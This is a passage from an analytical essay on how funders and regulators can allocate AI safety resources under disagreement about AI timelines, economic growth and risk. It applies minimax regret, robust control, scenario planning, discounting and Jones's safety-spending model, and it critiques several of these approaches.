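The minimum is V(*a*) = −λ ln E_q[e^(−L_a(T)/λ)]. On the pooled forecast, the long-term project yields 3 with probability 0.494 and otherwise yields nothing. With λ = 1, the expectation is 0.506 + 0.494 × e^(−3), or 0.530, so the project's value falls from 1.48 to −ln 0.530, or 0.63. The near-term project yields 2 with probability 0.400, so its expectation is 0.600 + 0.400 × e^(−2), or 0.654. Its value falls from 0.80 to 0.42.

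Setting the penalty parameter λ to 1 is extremely cautious here. The distribution that produces the figure of 0.63 gives only a 5% chance that AI arrives after year 8, while even the fast forecaster gives 20%. If the planner set λ to 2.2, the worst case for the long-term project would be about as bad as the fast forecast, and the project would be worth 1.01. She can't reuse either setting of λ in another problem, because λ is in the same units as the projects' values. If she doubled all the values, she would have to double λ to stay equally cautious.

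Robust control also gives her a reason to split the money. With λ = 1, her best choice is to give the long-term project 52%, which is worth 1.01 to her. The split hedges against uncertainty about the date, because it has some value whenever AI arrives after the first year. If λ is above about 4.9, she puts everything into the long-term project, as an expected-value planner with equal weights would.

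So far the planner has had to weight the forecasters to get a reference distribution. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* offers a method that doesn't need the weights. She lists "structured" models, which have a scientific rationale, and surrounds them with "unstructured" ones, which have none and serve only as a "protective belt" against error. Each unstructured model gets a penalty, scaled by λ, for its distance from the nearest structured one, and she then takes the worst case with the penalties included. An infinite λ rules out the unstructured models and leaves maxmin over the structured ones. With λ = 1 and both forecasts on the structured list, she gives the long-term project 28%, compared with 33% under maxmin.

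The method doesn't protect her against possibilities that the reference rules out, because the penalty is infinite for any distribution that gives them a positive probability. A constant hazard rate implies that AI arrives eventually, so she can't allow for a permanent ban, however small she makes λ. The formula also treats the values of 2 and 3 as known, although they are no more certain than the forecasts.

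She can't solve this by allowing for every possible error. As λ approaches zero, she takes seriously even a model in which AI is certain to arrive within a year, and every split becomes worthless. Hansen and Marinacci warn that allowing for too many kinds of misspecification may leave people with little of value to say about the decision. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* quotes the statistician George Box, who thought it "inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad". For AI timelines, the most serious errors are probably about what drives progress, and a general-purpose distance between distributions doesn't single them out.

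### Minimax regret

Another rule looks at how much better the planner could have done. Her regret under a forecast is the value of the best option on that forecast minus the value of the option she chose:

Regret(*a*, *i*) = max over *b* of Vᵢ(*b*) − Vᵢ(*a*).

Under minimax regret, she picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the long-term project gets a share *y*, her regret is 0.63*y* if the fast forecaster is right, because she should have put everything into the near-term project, and 1.99(1 − *y*) if the slow one is right. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at *y* = 0.76. She therefore gives the long-term project 76%, and her regret is 0.48 whichever forecaster is right.

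(This is the same 76% as the credence in the fast forecaster at which an expected-value planner switches projects. Both figures come from the ratio of the same two losses.)

The maxmin planner gives the long-term project only 33%, so her regret is 1.33 if the slow forecaster is right. She guards against a low value even where no choice could have produced a high one. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, calls maxmin decisions "often too conservative" and describes minimax regret as another way to make robust decisions.

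A planner who minimizes her maximum regret also avoids two problems that maxmin has with safety spending. When she subtracts the value of one option from another, the value the future would have without her money cancels out, so she doesn't have to decide which timeline is worse overall. She also doesn't reject every project that might fail. If a project costs 0.5 and turns out to be worth either 1.5 or nothing, her regret is 0.5 if she funds a failure and 1 if she passes up a success. She therefore gives the project two-thirds of its budget, while a maxmin planner gives it nothing.

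The drawback is that regret depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone proposes a campaign for an emergency pause that would take all the money and be worth 1.8 on the fast forecast and nothing on the slow one. The planner won't choose it, because her regret could be as high as 2.36. But it raises the best she could have done on the fast forecast from 1.23 to 1.8, so she now gives the long-term project 54% of the money instead of 76%. Under expected value or maxmin, an option she rejects wouldn't affect how she divides money between the other two.

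A grantmaker's options depend partly on who happened to apply. If an application she turns down can change where a fifth of her budget goes, applicants also have a reason to submit proposals they don't expect to win. She can limit this by comparing each project with the best use of the money she can think of, whether or not anyone has proposed it, but then she has to estimate how good that use would be.

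### A precedent from climate economics

Climate economists have had competing models for decades, and some have used regret to choose between policies. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 models by combining published accounts of population and economic growth, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions, and the damage from warming. They found the best policy for each model, tested each policy in all 100 models, and picked the one with the smallest maximum regret.

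The regret-based policy ends net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, nearly 30 years earlier than a policy that maximises average welfare with equal weight on every model. Under the regret-based policy, expected peak warming ranges from 1.8 to 2.6°C depending on which model is right, compared with 1.8 to 5°C across all the policies.

The result arises because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes on average about four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little, and at worst about 15 times as much. The largest regrets occur in models where warming permanently slows economic growth. Economists disagree about whether it does, but a planner who minimises regret acts largely to guard against that possibility, which averaging the models would dilute. The policy doesn't depend only on the extreme cases, though. When Rennels and colleagues minimised average regret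 instead, the path was nearly the same until 2050.

This is a good precedent for acting before the models agree, but it gives no guidance on which kind of AI safety work to do early. In the two-forecaster example, minimax regret favours the long-term project only because neglecting it could lose three times as much value as neglecting the near-term one. If the near-term project were worth 6 instead of 2, the long-term share would fall from 76% to 29%. Climate economists could use their models to work out which mistake was worse, but an AI safety planner has to rely on estimates of leverage, which are at least as uncertain as the timelines.

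The study also shows how much the result depends on the list of candidate policies. Each of the 100 candidates is the best policy for some model, so the procedure can't choose a compromise that isn't best for any model. In the two-forecaster example, the same procedure would compare only the two pure projects and put everything into the long-term one, with a maximum regret of 0.63. It would miss the 76% split, which lowers maximum regret to 0.48. AI forecasters also have far fewer models to combine. Sarma and colleagues describe the field as young, with few independent models and no systematic attempts by outside researchers to reproduce their results.

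### Looking for the futures where a plan fails

Rennels and colleagues adapt robust decision making, an approach RAND researchers have long used for problems such as water supply. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that when experts are sure to be surprised, analyses that rely on predictions can undermine trust and lead to bad decisions. He recommends using many models, continuing to learn, and involving the people affected in working out the solution.

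The analyst starts with a plan instead of a forecast. She runs it through thousands of simulated futures, each with a different combination of assumptions, and decides what would count as failure. She then searches for a simple description of the futures in which the plan fails. The planner can keep the plan and watch for signs that one of those futures is coming, or change the plan to cover them, in which case the analyst tests the new version.

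We can do a very small version of this with the two-forecaster example. We count the plan that gives 76% to the long-term project as failing if it achieves less than half of what the better project would have achieved alone. We let the hazard rate take any constant value, and we vary the time the new research field needs to mature.

| Years the field needs to mature | The plan fails if the median arrival is sooner than |
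|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 years |
| 8 | 2.9 years |
| 12 | 4.1 years |

So the plan fails when the median is less than about a third of the time the field needs. Knowing this threshold is more useful to the planner than knowing an average over all the futures, because she can see what to watch. She should move money to the near-term project if the forecasts shorten or the field develops more slowly than she hoped. Cook's Monte Carlo test of spending schedules also used many random futures, but it compared average results, which can hide this kind of failure.

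Robust decision making still requires judgement about probabilities, though. An even split would always pass this test, because half the money always achieves at least half as much as all of it would. If the planner tightened the standard to 80% of the best result, no split would pass in every future, and she would have to decide which failures to accept. That is hard without some idea of how likely they are.

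### RAND's advice for AI

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, applies the same thinking to AI. (Language models drafted most of its text, under human direction and review.) The report advises planners to use forecasts to build scenarios instead of optimising for a single date. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues think governments should prepare for AI the same way.

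They consider the common argument that people should plan for an early arrival because being unprepared would do more harm than preparing too soon. On this view, if AI arrives in 2050, a government that started in the 2020s will only have built up expertise earlier than it needed to. They reply that early rules can burden small companies and discourage research, and that this harm is easy to underestimate because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. The argument could also justify almost any amount of spending.

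They propose separating policies that are useful in every scenario from those that depend on when AI will come. The first group includes technical expertise in government, the capacity to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends, and forums for international coordination. The second includes strict near-term safety requirements, which assume that AI will come soon, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs, which assumes that it won't. Policymakers should say openly what date such policies assume and be ready to revise them.

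They also match the timing of each policy to a different kind of evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in pre-release tests. Support for research should continue regardless of forecasts, because programmes take years to mature. Help for workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages, but governments need to build the systems to deliver it before then.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) gives similar advice for emergencies. Governments would list the capabilities they might need across many AI scenarios. The full list would cost far more than they could afford, so they would favour capabilities that are valuable in many scenarios and those that protect cheaply against the most severe ones. They would review the choice whenever conditions reached thresholds agreed in advance.

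Sarma and colleagues suggest two such signposts: AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revise assumptions behind longer timelines. But they warn against "trip wires" that trigger a response automatically, because people dispute what a threshold means when AI crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances. They note that AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone has changed policy much.

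That history could equally justify firmer commitments. If officials explain away every milestone, a signpost that only triggers discussion may achieve nothing. A reasonable compromise is to commit in advance to small steps, such as releasing a tenth of a reserve fund, and leave the large ones to judgement.

### "Anytime" safety work

Google DeepMind's research plan aims to be robust to uncertainty about dates in a different way, by using "anytime" mitigations that can be added quickly. Shah and colleagues say that some other approaches could provide stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time. The methods they prefer are more ad hoc and empirical, with "rough edges".

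The plan also allows for the possibility that training fails. Developers would try to train AI systems to do what people intend, but would separately monitor the systems and restrict their access. This protects against a mistaken model of how training shapes AI, and nobody has to estimate how likely the mistake is.

But the plan relies on other assumptions about how AI develops. One is approximate continuity, meaning that more computing power and research won't suddenly produce a large jump in general capabilities. If that holds, developers can test their methods on each generation of AI before building the next. Shah and colleagues leave even more powerful capabilities, and the new risks of superintelligence, for later research. So an anytime approach is robust to uncertainty about when AI arrives, but it could fail if AI develops differently than the plan assumes.

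RAND's proposals have roughly the opposite strengths. Expertise and institutions would remain useful if a new kind of AI replaced today's, but they take time to build. Sarma and colleagues admit that many of these preparations may not be ready under the shortest credible timelines. If a government needs three years to set up a capable evaluation body, the fast forecaster gives a 45% chance that AI arrives first.

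The numerical example gives a rough idea of which kind of robustness is worth more. If the near-term safeguards were ready immediately instead of after a year, their value would rise from 1.23 to 1.60 on the fast forecast and from 0.37 to 0.43 on the slow one. If they still took a year but kept half their value after year 8, they would be worth 1.44 on the fast forecast and 1.15 on the slow one, more than triple the original 0.37. Designing safeguards to survive a change of technology therefore seems well worth some delay, unless one is nearly sure the fast forecast is right.

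### What robustness costs

People who argue for robust plans often leave out what the planner gives up. Here is the share of expected value she loses with each split, compared with the best she could do if she knew the right weight for the fast forecaster. Returns are constant, as before.

| Rule (share for long-term project) | Right weight is 10% | Right weight is 50% | Right weight is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
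| Everything on the long-term project (100%) | 0% | 0% | 32% |
| Minimax regret (76%) | 19% | 11% | 24% |
| Robust control, λ = 1 (52%) | 38% | 22% | 17% |
| Maxmin (33%) | 53% | 31% | 11% |
| Everything on the near-term project (0%) | 79% | 46% | 0% |

The minimax regret split has the smallest maximum loss in the table, at 24%. Putting everything into the long-term project loses 32% in the last column and nothing in the other two. A planner who chooses the minimax regret split therefore accepts a loss of 11% or 19% in those two cases to reduce her loss in the last by eight points. That isn't obviously worthwhile, and she can judge it only by considering how likely the last case is.

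With diminishing returns, a robust split can lose almost no expected value. If each project's payoff scales with the square root of its funding, minimax regret gives the long-term project 71%, and an equal-weight expected-value planner gives it 77%. She would lose only 0.3% of her expected value by switching to the minimax-regret split. Maxmin gives the project 20%, and switching to that would still lose her 18%. So a large foundation that runs into diminishing returns can minimise regret with little loss of expected value, while a small donor whose money hardly affects returns may lose a lot.

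A robust project, meaning one that is equally valuable on both forecasts, is different from a robust split between projects. A planner who gives the forecasts equal weight and faces constant returns should choose such a project only if it is worth more than 1.48, which is more than the near-term project is worth even if the fast forecaster is right. Evaluation capacity might well be that valuable, but a project that is useful in every scenario isn't necessarily very useful in any of them. RAND's categories show which projects depend on a date, but a funder still has to estimate how much good the others would do.

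### Guarantees when safety research may be weak

Planners may be wrong about more than timelines. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks what a regulator can promise without knowing how productive safety research will be between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI. This uncertainty is about how much safety research can achieve once AI is very capable, not about when AI becomes that capable.

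In the model, an AI lab divides its computing power between capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. The regulator promises to cap the monthly hazard of a catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, so that a rival can't overtake. Both promises have to hold at every productivity the regulator can't rule out.

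Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies the hazard of all later AI by e^(−S). Without this protection, the hazard from operating the final AI system would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling of 0.0492. The lab therefore needs S to reach at least the natural log of that ratio, about 4.05, which is equivalent to halving the hazard 5.8 times.

Diminishing returns limit how fast the lab can learn. At full speed it uses 5% of its computing power for safety, and a month of research removes 8.3% of later hazard. If it used all its computing power for safety, it would learn only about 2.7 times as fast and would need 2.9 months for each halving of that hazard. Meeting the ceiling therefore takes at least 17.2 months.

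Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, so the lab has 30 months. Dividing 17.2 by 30 gives 0.57. If safety research might be less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator can't guarantee both promises, whatever rule it uses. Even at 0.57, the lab would have to spend everything on safety for all 30 months, leaving nothing for developing AI.

Gan then describes a policy that works down to a productivity of 0.69. The lab spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so it needs only an eighth of the total for capabilities, instead of half, and puts the rest into safety. At a productivity of 0.69, this leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% for unrestricted development at the productivity Gan assumes. Customers get nothing for 30 months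 and lose 13% of the value of five years of service. Gan doesn't know whether any policy would fulfill both promises at productivities between 0.57 and 0.69.

The regulator guarantees only that the hazard won't exceed the ceiling, and a hazard that stayed at the ceiling for 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. The actual risk is much lower because the hazard is below the ceiling most of the time, but the regulator doesn't guarantee that. And if the regulator can't rule out that safety research is almost useless, it can't guarantee a ceiling below 2.82. A maxmin planner has the same difficulty with projects that might do no good.

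A policy can also be useful without guaranteeing a ceiling. With the productivity Gan assumes, a 12-month pause at the start that moves research computing power into safety, followed by the original development path, cuts the total risk from 75% to 15%, though it still breaks the monthly ceiling later. A regulator who cared about total risk might prefer this pause to a rule that kept risk under the ceiling but cost more.

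Slowing capability research can also raise the risk of catastrophe under one of the possibilities it is meant to guard against. If safety research does nothing, a rule that holds capability research to 7.7% of computing power raises that risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer operating dangerous systems.

The 17.2 months and the 0.57 come from a scenario that Gan calibrated to the AI Futures Project's judgements, including the 75% risk. He calls the magnitudes "judgments, not estimates". He fitted the productivity of safety research by assuming that a 12-month pause would have the effect the group expects from a system of outside risk assessments. He also set the ceiling so that a lab slowing down just enough to stay within it would use exactly the year available. A lower starting risk leaves both thresholds unchanged, because he lowers the ceiling along with it.

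The model also assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whatever the rule, that the rival is a fixed deadline instead of a competitor who reacts, and that assessors can measure the hazard. The policy of learning first also relies on early safety knowledge continuing to protect much more capable AI. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as capabilities rise, the policy needs safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes, and 0.69 is no longer enough. So the guarantee covers a range of productivities within this one model, but doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong.

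Gan's analysis does show how valuable better evidence would be. If the regulator can rule out every productivity below the assumed value, rather than only those below 0.69, the smallest loss to customers under any version of the policy falls from 13% of five years of service to 4.1%. Nobody has yet measured how much safety research lowers the hazard, or how much of what researchers learn from one generation of AI applies to the next.

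## Disagreement about economic growth

A planner who knew when AI would arrive would still not know how fast the economy would grow afterwards. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several published scenarios, ranging from one in which AI adds about 0.12% a year to output to one in which growth reaches 30% a year by 2030. Growth matters for safety work because it changes what later benefits are worth today, how much people would pay to stay alive, and how much money funders will have.

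### What economists expect

The most detailed evidence comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only a few percent of invited experts completed it. The economists who did were younger and less cited than those invited, so Karger and colleagues reweighted their answers by experience and region.

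Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely businesses use it. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% probability, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

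The table gives each group's median forecast of annual growth in US gross domestic product (GDP), averaged over the five years before each date.

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, if AI progress is rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI professionals | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
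| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The typical economist thinks that even if AI could outdo people at most tasks by 2030, the economy would grow more slowly than it did from 1951 to 1973, when growth averaged about 4%. In their written explanations, economists most often said that new technologies take decades to spread, as electricity and personal computers did. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, the respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles.

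### How much a settled timeline would help

Karger and colleagues then asked where the spread in the economists' forecasts comes from. They combined the slow and moderate scenarios and applied the law of total variance, used earlier to separate disagreement about arrival dates from each forecaster's own uncertainty. The result for growth to 2030 is below.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
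| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth, given the scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth, given the scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

The last two rows add up to about 5%. A commentary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) attributes all of that to disagreement about AI capabilities, but nearly all of it is each economist's own uncertainty. If every economist adopted the same probability for rapid progress, only about 0.3% of the variance would disappear.

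Even learning which scenario will happen would, on average, reduce the standard deviation of the growth forecast only from 1.49 percentage points to about 1.46. Learning that progress will be rapid would increase it to 1.98, because economists are much less sure what growth would be in that case.

In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular expert panel answered a shorter version of the survey. Its members gave rapid progress a higher probability than Karger's respondents had, but their growth forecasts were about the same.

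I would not treat the 5% as a constant of nature, though.

 

The figure depends on how Karger and colleagues set up the calculation. By combining the slow and moderate scenarios, they counted the difference between the two as uncertainty about growth rather than about AI. Based on the median forecasts, keeping all three scenarios separate would raise the share due to the pace of AI from about 5% to between 8% and 9%. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents may have imagined different things under the same label. For 2050, any uncertainty about AI progress after 2030 counts as uncertainty within a scenario.

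The cap on extreme forecasts matters more. Karger and colleagues counted any growth above 10% a year as 10%, to stop outliers from dominating. With this cap, adding a 1% chance of 30% growth to the economists' pooled forecast raises its variance by only about a quarter; without it, the variance would more than quadruple. So the decomposition describes disagreement about ordinary growth fairly well, but captures little of the disagreement about explosive growth. This may partly explain why it conflicts with Cunningham's earlier argument that people disagree mainly about how capable AI will become.

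### Discounting when growth is uncertain

An extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. If people will be richer in 20 years, a benefit that increases their consumption then is worth less than the same benefit now. The Ramsey rule, named after the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, gives the annual discount rate:

r = ρ + θ × g.

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, and ρ is pure time preference, or how much less the planner cares about people simply because they live later. The curvature parameter θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If θ is 1.5, doubling someone's consumption reduces the value of an extra dollar to about 35% of what it was.

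Suppose that ρ is zero, θ is 1.5, and the planner considers growth of 2% and 20% equally likely. The discount rates are 3% and 30%, so a dollar of benefit in 20 years is worth e^(−0.6), or 0.55, if growth is slow and e^(−6), or 0.0025, if it is fast.

The economist Martin Weitzman pointed out in 1998 that a planner should average the discount factors rather than the rates, because the factors are what the benefit is worth in each case. The average factor here is 0.28, which implies a rate of 6.4%. Averaging the two rates instead gives 16.5%, which would value the benefit at 0.037, less than a seventh of the right figure.

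| Years until the benefit | Factor at 2% growth | Factor at 20% growth | Average factor | Implied annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 12.3% |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.0025 | 0.28 | 6.4% |
| 100 | 0.05 | Almost zero | 0.025 | 3.7% |

The implied rate falls towards 3% over time because the slow-growth case accounts for nearly all of the average. At 20 years, it hardly matters whether fast growth means 20% or 30%, but halving the probability of slow growth roughly halves the value of the benefit. A planner who treats growth as ambiguous has no such probability and knows only that the benefit is worth between 0.0025 and 0.55.

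This average is right only if the benefit is the same size in both cases. If a project is beneficial only when growth is fast, the planner has to multiply its benefit by the factor for fast growth before averaging, which makes the project worth almost nothing.

### Why extinction is different

Preventing extinction lets rich people go on living rather than giving them a bit more to spend, and being rich doesn't make their lives less valuable. So the planner can't simply multiply the value of a life today by the discount factor for consumption.

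A rough calculation shows how much this matters. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which is about 180 years of average consumption. Spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left, that makes each year of life worth about 4.5 years of consumption. With θ at 1.5 and today's consumption set to 1, a year of life is then worth

u(c) = 6.5 − 2/√c.

| In 20 years | 2% growth | 20% growth |
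|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person (today = 1) | 1.5 | 55 |
| Value today of one extra unit of consumption | 0.55 | 0.0025 |
| Value today of one year of life | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| Years of consumption people would then give up for a year of life | 5.9 | 46 |

With fast growth, the extra consumption is worth about 1/220 as much as with slow growth, but the year of life is worth 28% more. Discounting today's value of life at 30% a year would undervalue that year by a factor of more than 500.

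In the last row, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites earlier work by Jones showing that this can make it best for a rich society to slow or even stop developing a dangerous technology.

How much growth adds to the value of survival depends on the curvature, θ. In the formula above, a year of life can never be worth more than 6.5, however rich people become. A planner should therefore refuse to trade today's consumption for unlimited consumption if the trade carried more than a 31% risk of immediate extinction. If θ is 1, there is no ceiling, and a large enough increase in consumption would justify almost any risk of extinction.

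Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find the same dependence in a fuller model. If there is a ceiling on how good life can get, their planner may prefer not to develop transformative AI when she can't eliminate the extinction risk. Without a ceiling, the gains from growth can outweigh the risk, though she would still pay a lot to reduce it. Jones (2024) asked what risk of extinction people should accept for 10% annual growth. He found that the acceptable risk could be fairly large if AI also reduced mortality. That makes sense, because extra years of life aren't subject to the ceiling on how good each year can be.

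Growth also affects how much money is available for safety work. Savings that keep pace with the economy would grow 55-fold in 20 years at 20% growth and 1.5-fold at 2%. But if the fast growth comes from advanced AI, most of that money will arrive too late to prevent an AI takeover. A funder who expects explosive growth after AI arrives therefore has little reason to save, and might even want to borrow.

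### Jones's model of safety spending

Jones's 2025 paper asks how much of its income a society should spend on reducing existential risk from AI. People choose between consumption now, c, and spending on safety, x, out of income y:

maximise u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y.

V is the value of the rest of their lives, β discounts it, and δ(x) is the probability of extinction, which happens once, at the end of a period of T years. Spending lowers that probability, but only down to a floor:

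δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx).

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Unlimited spending would eliminate a fraction φ of it. The parameter α measures how effective spending is, and Jones sets it by asking what fraction ξ of the avoidable risk would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on safety.

At the best level of spending, the share of income that goes to safety, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × (value of remaining life ÷ annual consumption),

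where η is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% increase in spending. If η is 0.01, the risk is 1% and remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 0.018. Society should then spend about 1.8% of GDP on safety.

For his main results, Jones uses the following values.

| Parameter | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
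| Fraction of the risk that spending can eliminate (φ) | 0.5 | 0–1 |
| Fraction of the avoidable risk removed by a year's GDP (ξ) | 0.5 | 0–0.99 |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the risk (T) | 10 | 5–20 |

He sets θ at 2 and the annual discount factor at 0.99, and gives no weight to future generations. With the baseline values, the best share is 15.8% of GDP a year. If the risk is only 0.5%, the best share falls to 8.3%.

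Jones then drew the five parameters at random 10 million times, with every value in each range equally likely, and solved the model for each draw. Jones reports that the best share averages 8.1% of GDP. The average rises to 18.4% with modest concern for future generations, and to 20.7% if the risk could be as high as 10%.

In 33.1% of the main draws, though, the best share is zero. This happens when the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it, so even the first dollar isn't worth spending. In Jones's approximation, society should spend nothing if ξ × T × W is below 1, where W is what people would pay, in years of GDP, to remove all the avoidable risk. At the baseline, this product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6.

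### Whether the model counts the whole cost

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with that value of W. People would pay at most 60% of one year's GDP, or 6% a year for ten years, to remove all of the avoidable risk. But in the model they spend 15.8% a year for ten years, or 158% of one year's GDP, to remove only about two-thirds of that risk.

The likely explanation is that the model counts the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the lost consumption from only one. Jones labelled the January 2025 version preliminary, but the March version has the same equations and baseline. His simpler argument at the start of the paper doesn't have this problem, because he takes the $100,000 that each person would pay to avoid a 1% risk and spreads it over the years until the risk arrives.

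If the model includes the cost of all ten years of spending, the best share of GDP to spend at the baseline is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4%. By a rough calculation, it would be worthwhile in about 15% of the draws in the main simulation, instead of 67%, and the average best share would be well below 1%.

The conclusion that society should spend several percent of GDP on safety can still hold, but it requires a much higher risk than the 1% Jones assumed. He chose 1% to be cautious, and he cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With the cost corrected and the other baseline values unchanged, a 5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of GDP a year, and a 10% risk justifies 15.8%.

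Disagreement about growth matters less here than disagreement about risk. With θ at 2, even unlimited growth would raise the value of a future year of life by only about a fifth. At a 5% risk, that would increase the best share of GDP to spend on safety from 8.3% to about 10%, whereas doubling the risk would nearly double it.

### What averaging over the parameters assumes

Jones draws parameters from fixed ranges and so treats disagreement about them as risk. The view that AI poses almost no danger and the view that the danger is 2% both become draws from one distribution. Lashkari's worst-case objective would not require that distribution.

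Jones finds the best share for each draw and then averages those shares. The resulting 8.1% is what society would spend on average if it learned the true parameters before choosing, so it is also not the amount that an uncertain society should spend. A society that has to choose before it knows the parameters should pick the single share with the highest expected utility across all the draws.

The amount society should spend without knowing the risk can differ a lot from the average of what it would spend if it knew. Suppose, with the cost corrected, that the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 18%. If society knew which, it would spend nothing at 2% and 22% of GDP at 18%, an average of 11%. If it has to decide without knowing, it faces an overall risk of 10% and should spend 15.8% of GDP.

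Jones also draws each parameter independently, although people's opinions about them may be linked. Someone who thinks superhuman AI is very dangerous may also think that money can do little about it. If the people with the highest estimates of the risk always had the lowest estimates of how much of it is avoidable, the average avoidable risk would fall from 0.5% to 0.33%. If the two estimates rose together, the average would rise to 0.67%. So the simulation needs assumptions about how opinions about the parameters are correlated, as well as a range for each parameter.

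### What interest rates can reveal

Bond markets, like surveys, can provide evidence of what people expect. Investors bet on future growth whenever they buy long-term bonds. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish therefore argue in a 2024 working paper that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should reflect expectations about transformative AI.

Investors have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or if they expect AI to kill everyone. Either expectation pushes interest rates up, because borrowers have to offer more to attract savings. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) uses this reasoning to argue that investors did not expect transformative AI soon.

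Interest rates are useful evidence against the view that investors are confident of explosive growth. In the Ramsey example, certainty of 20% growth would raise the rate from 3% to 30%, which would be obvious. But smaller probabilities are harder to detect. If investors gave a 10% chance to 20% growth over the next 20 years and otherwise expected 2%, the 20-year rate would be only 3.5%. A 10% chance of extinction within 20 years would have the same effect. Government borrowing or a change in saving habits could easily move rates by half a percentage point, so an observer could not be sure that AI was responsible, or tell whether investors had growth or extinction in mind.

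Interest rates also reflect expectations about AI only through expectations about growth or survival. Suppose investors agree with the median economist in Karger's survey and then become certain that AI progress will be rapid. Their growth forecast for the period to 2030 would rise from 2.5% to 3.3%, and with θ at 1.5, interest rates would rise by about 1.2 percentage points. Investors could therefore expect very capable AI within a few years without rates looking unusual.

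Even investors who expect extinction may not move interest rates much. They can profit from being right only by borrowing money and spending it before extinction, and few lenders offer large loans to people who don't plan to repay them.

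## When funders keep their own forecasts

Several foundations pay for AI safety work, and each can act on its own forecast. Suppose the fast and slow forecasters each run a fund with half a unit of money. With constant returns, the fast funder puts everything into the near-term project and the slow funder puts everything into the long-term one. The money is split evenly, which neither would have chosen for the whole unit. A single planner who averaged their forecasts with equal weights would have put it all into the long-term project.

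| | Value on fast forecast | Value on slow forecast | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each funder backs her favourite | 0.92 | 1.36 | 1.14 |
| One planner uses the average forecast | 0.61 | 2.36 | 1.48 |

The separate funders lose 23% of the expected value when it is calculated with the average forecast, but neither funder believes that forecast. The fast funder prefers the even split and the slow funder prefers the planner's choice, so neither result is better for both. Anyone who calls the planner's result better has to argue that the average forecast is the right standard for a group.

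### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Economists often start from the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects that people can agree on a policy for reasons that contradict each other. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some would welcome the end of their backward way of life, and expect the bridge to bring in enough products and people to end it. The rest want to keep it, and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, and thinks it gives an outside funder no reason to build the bridge.

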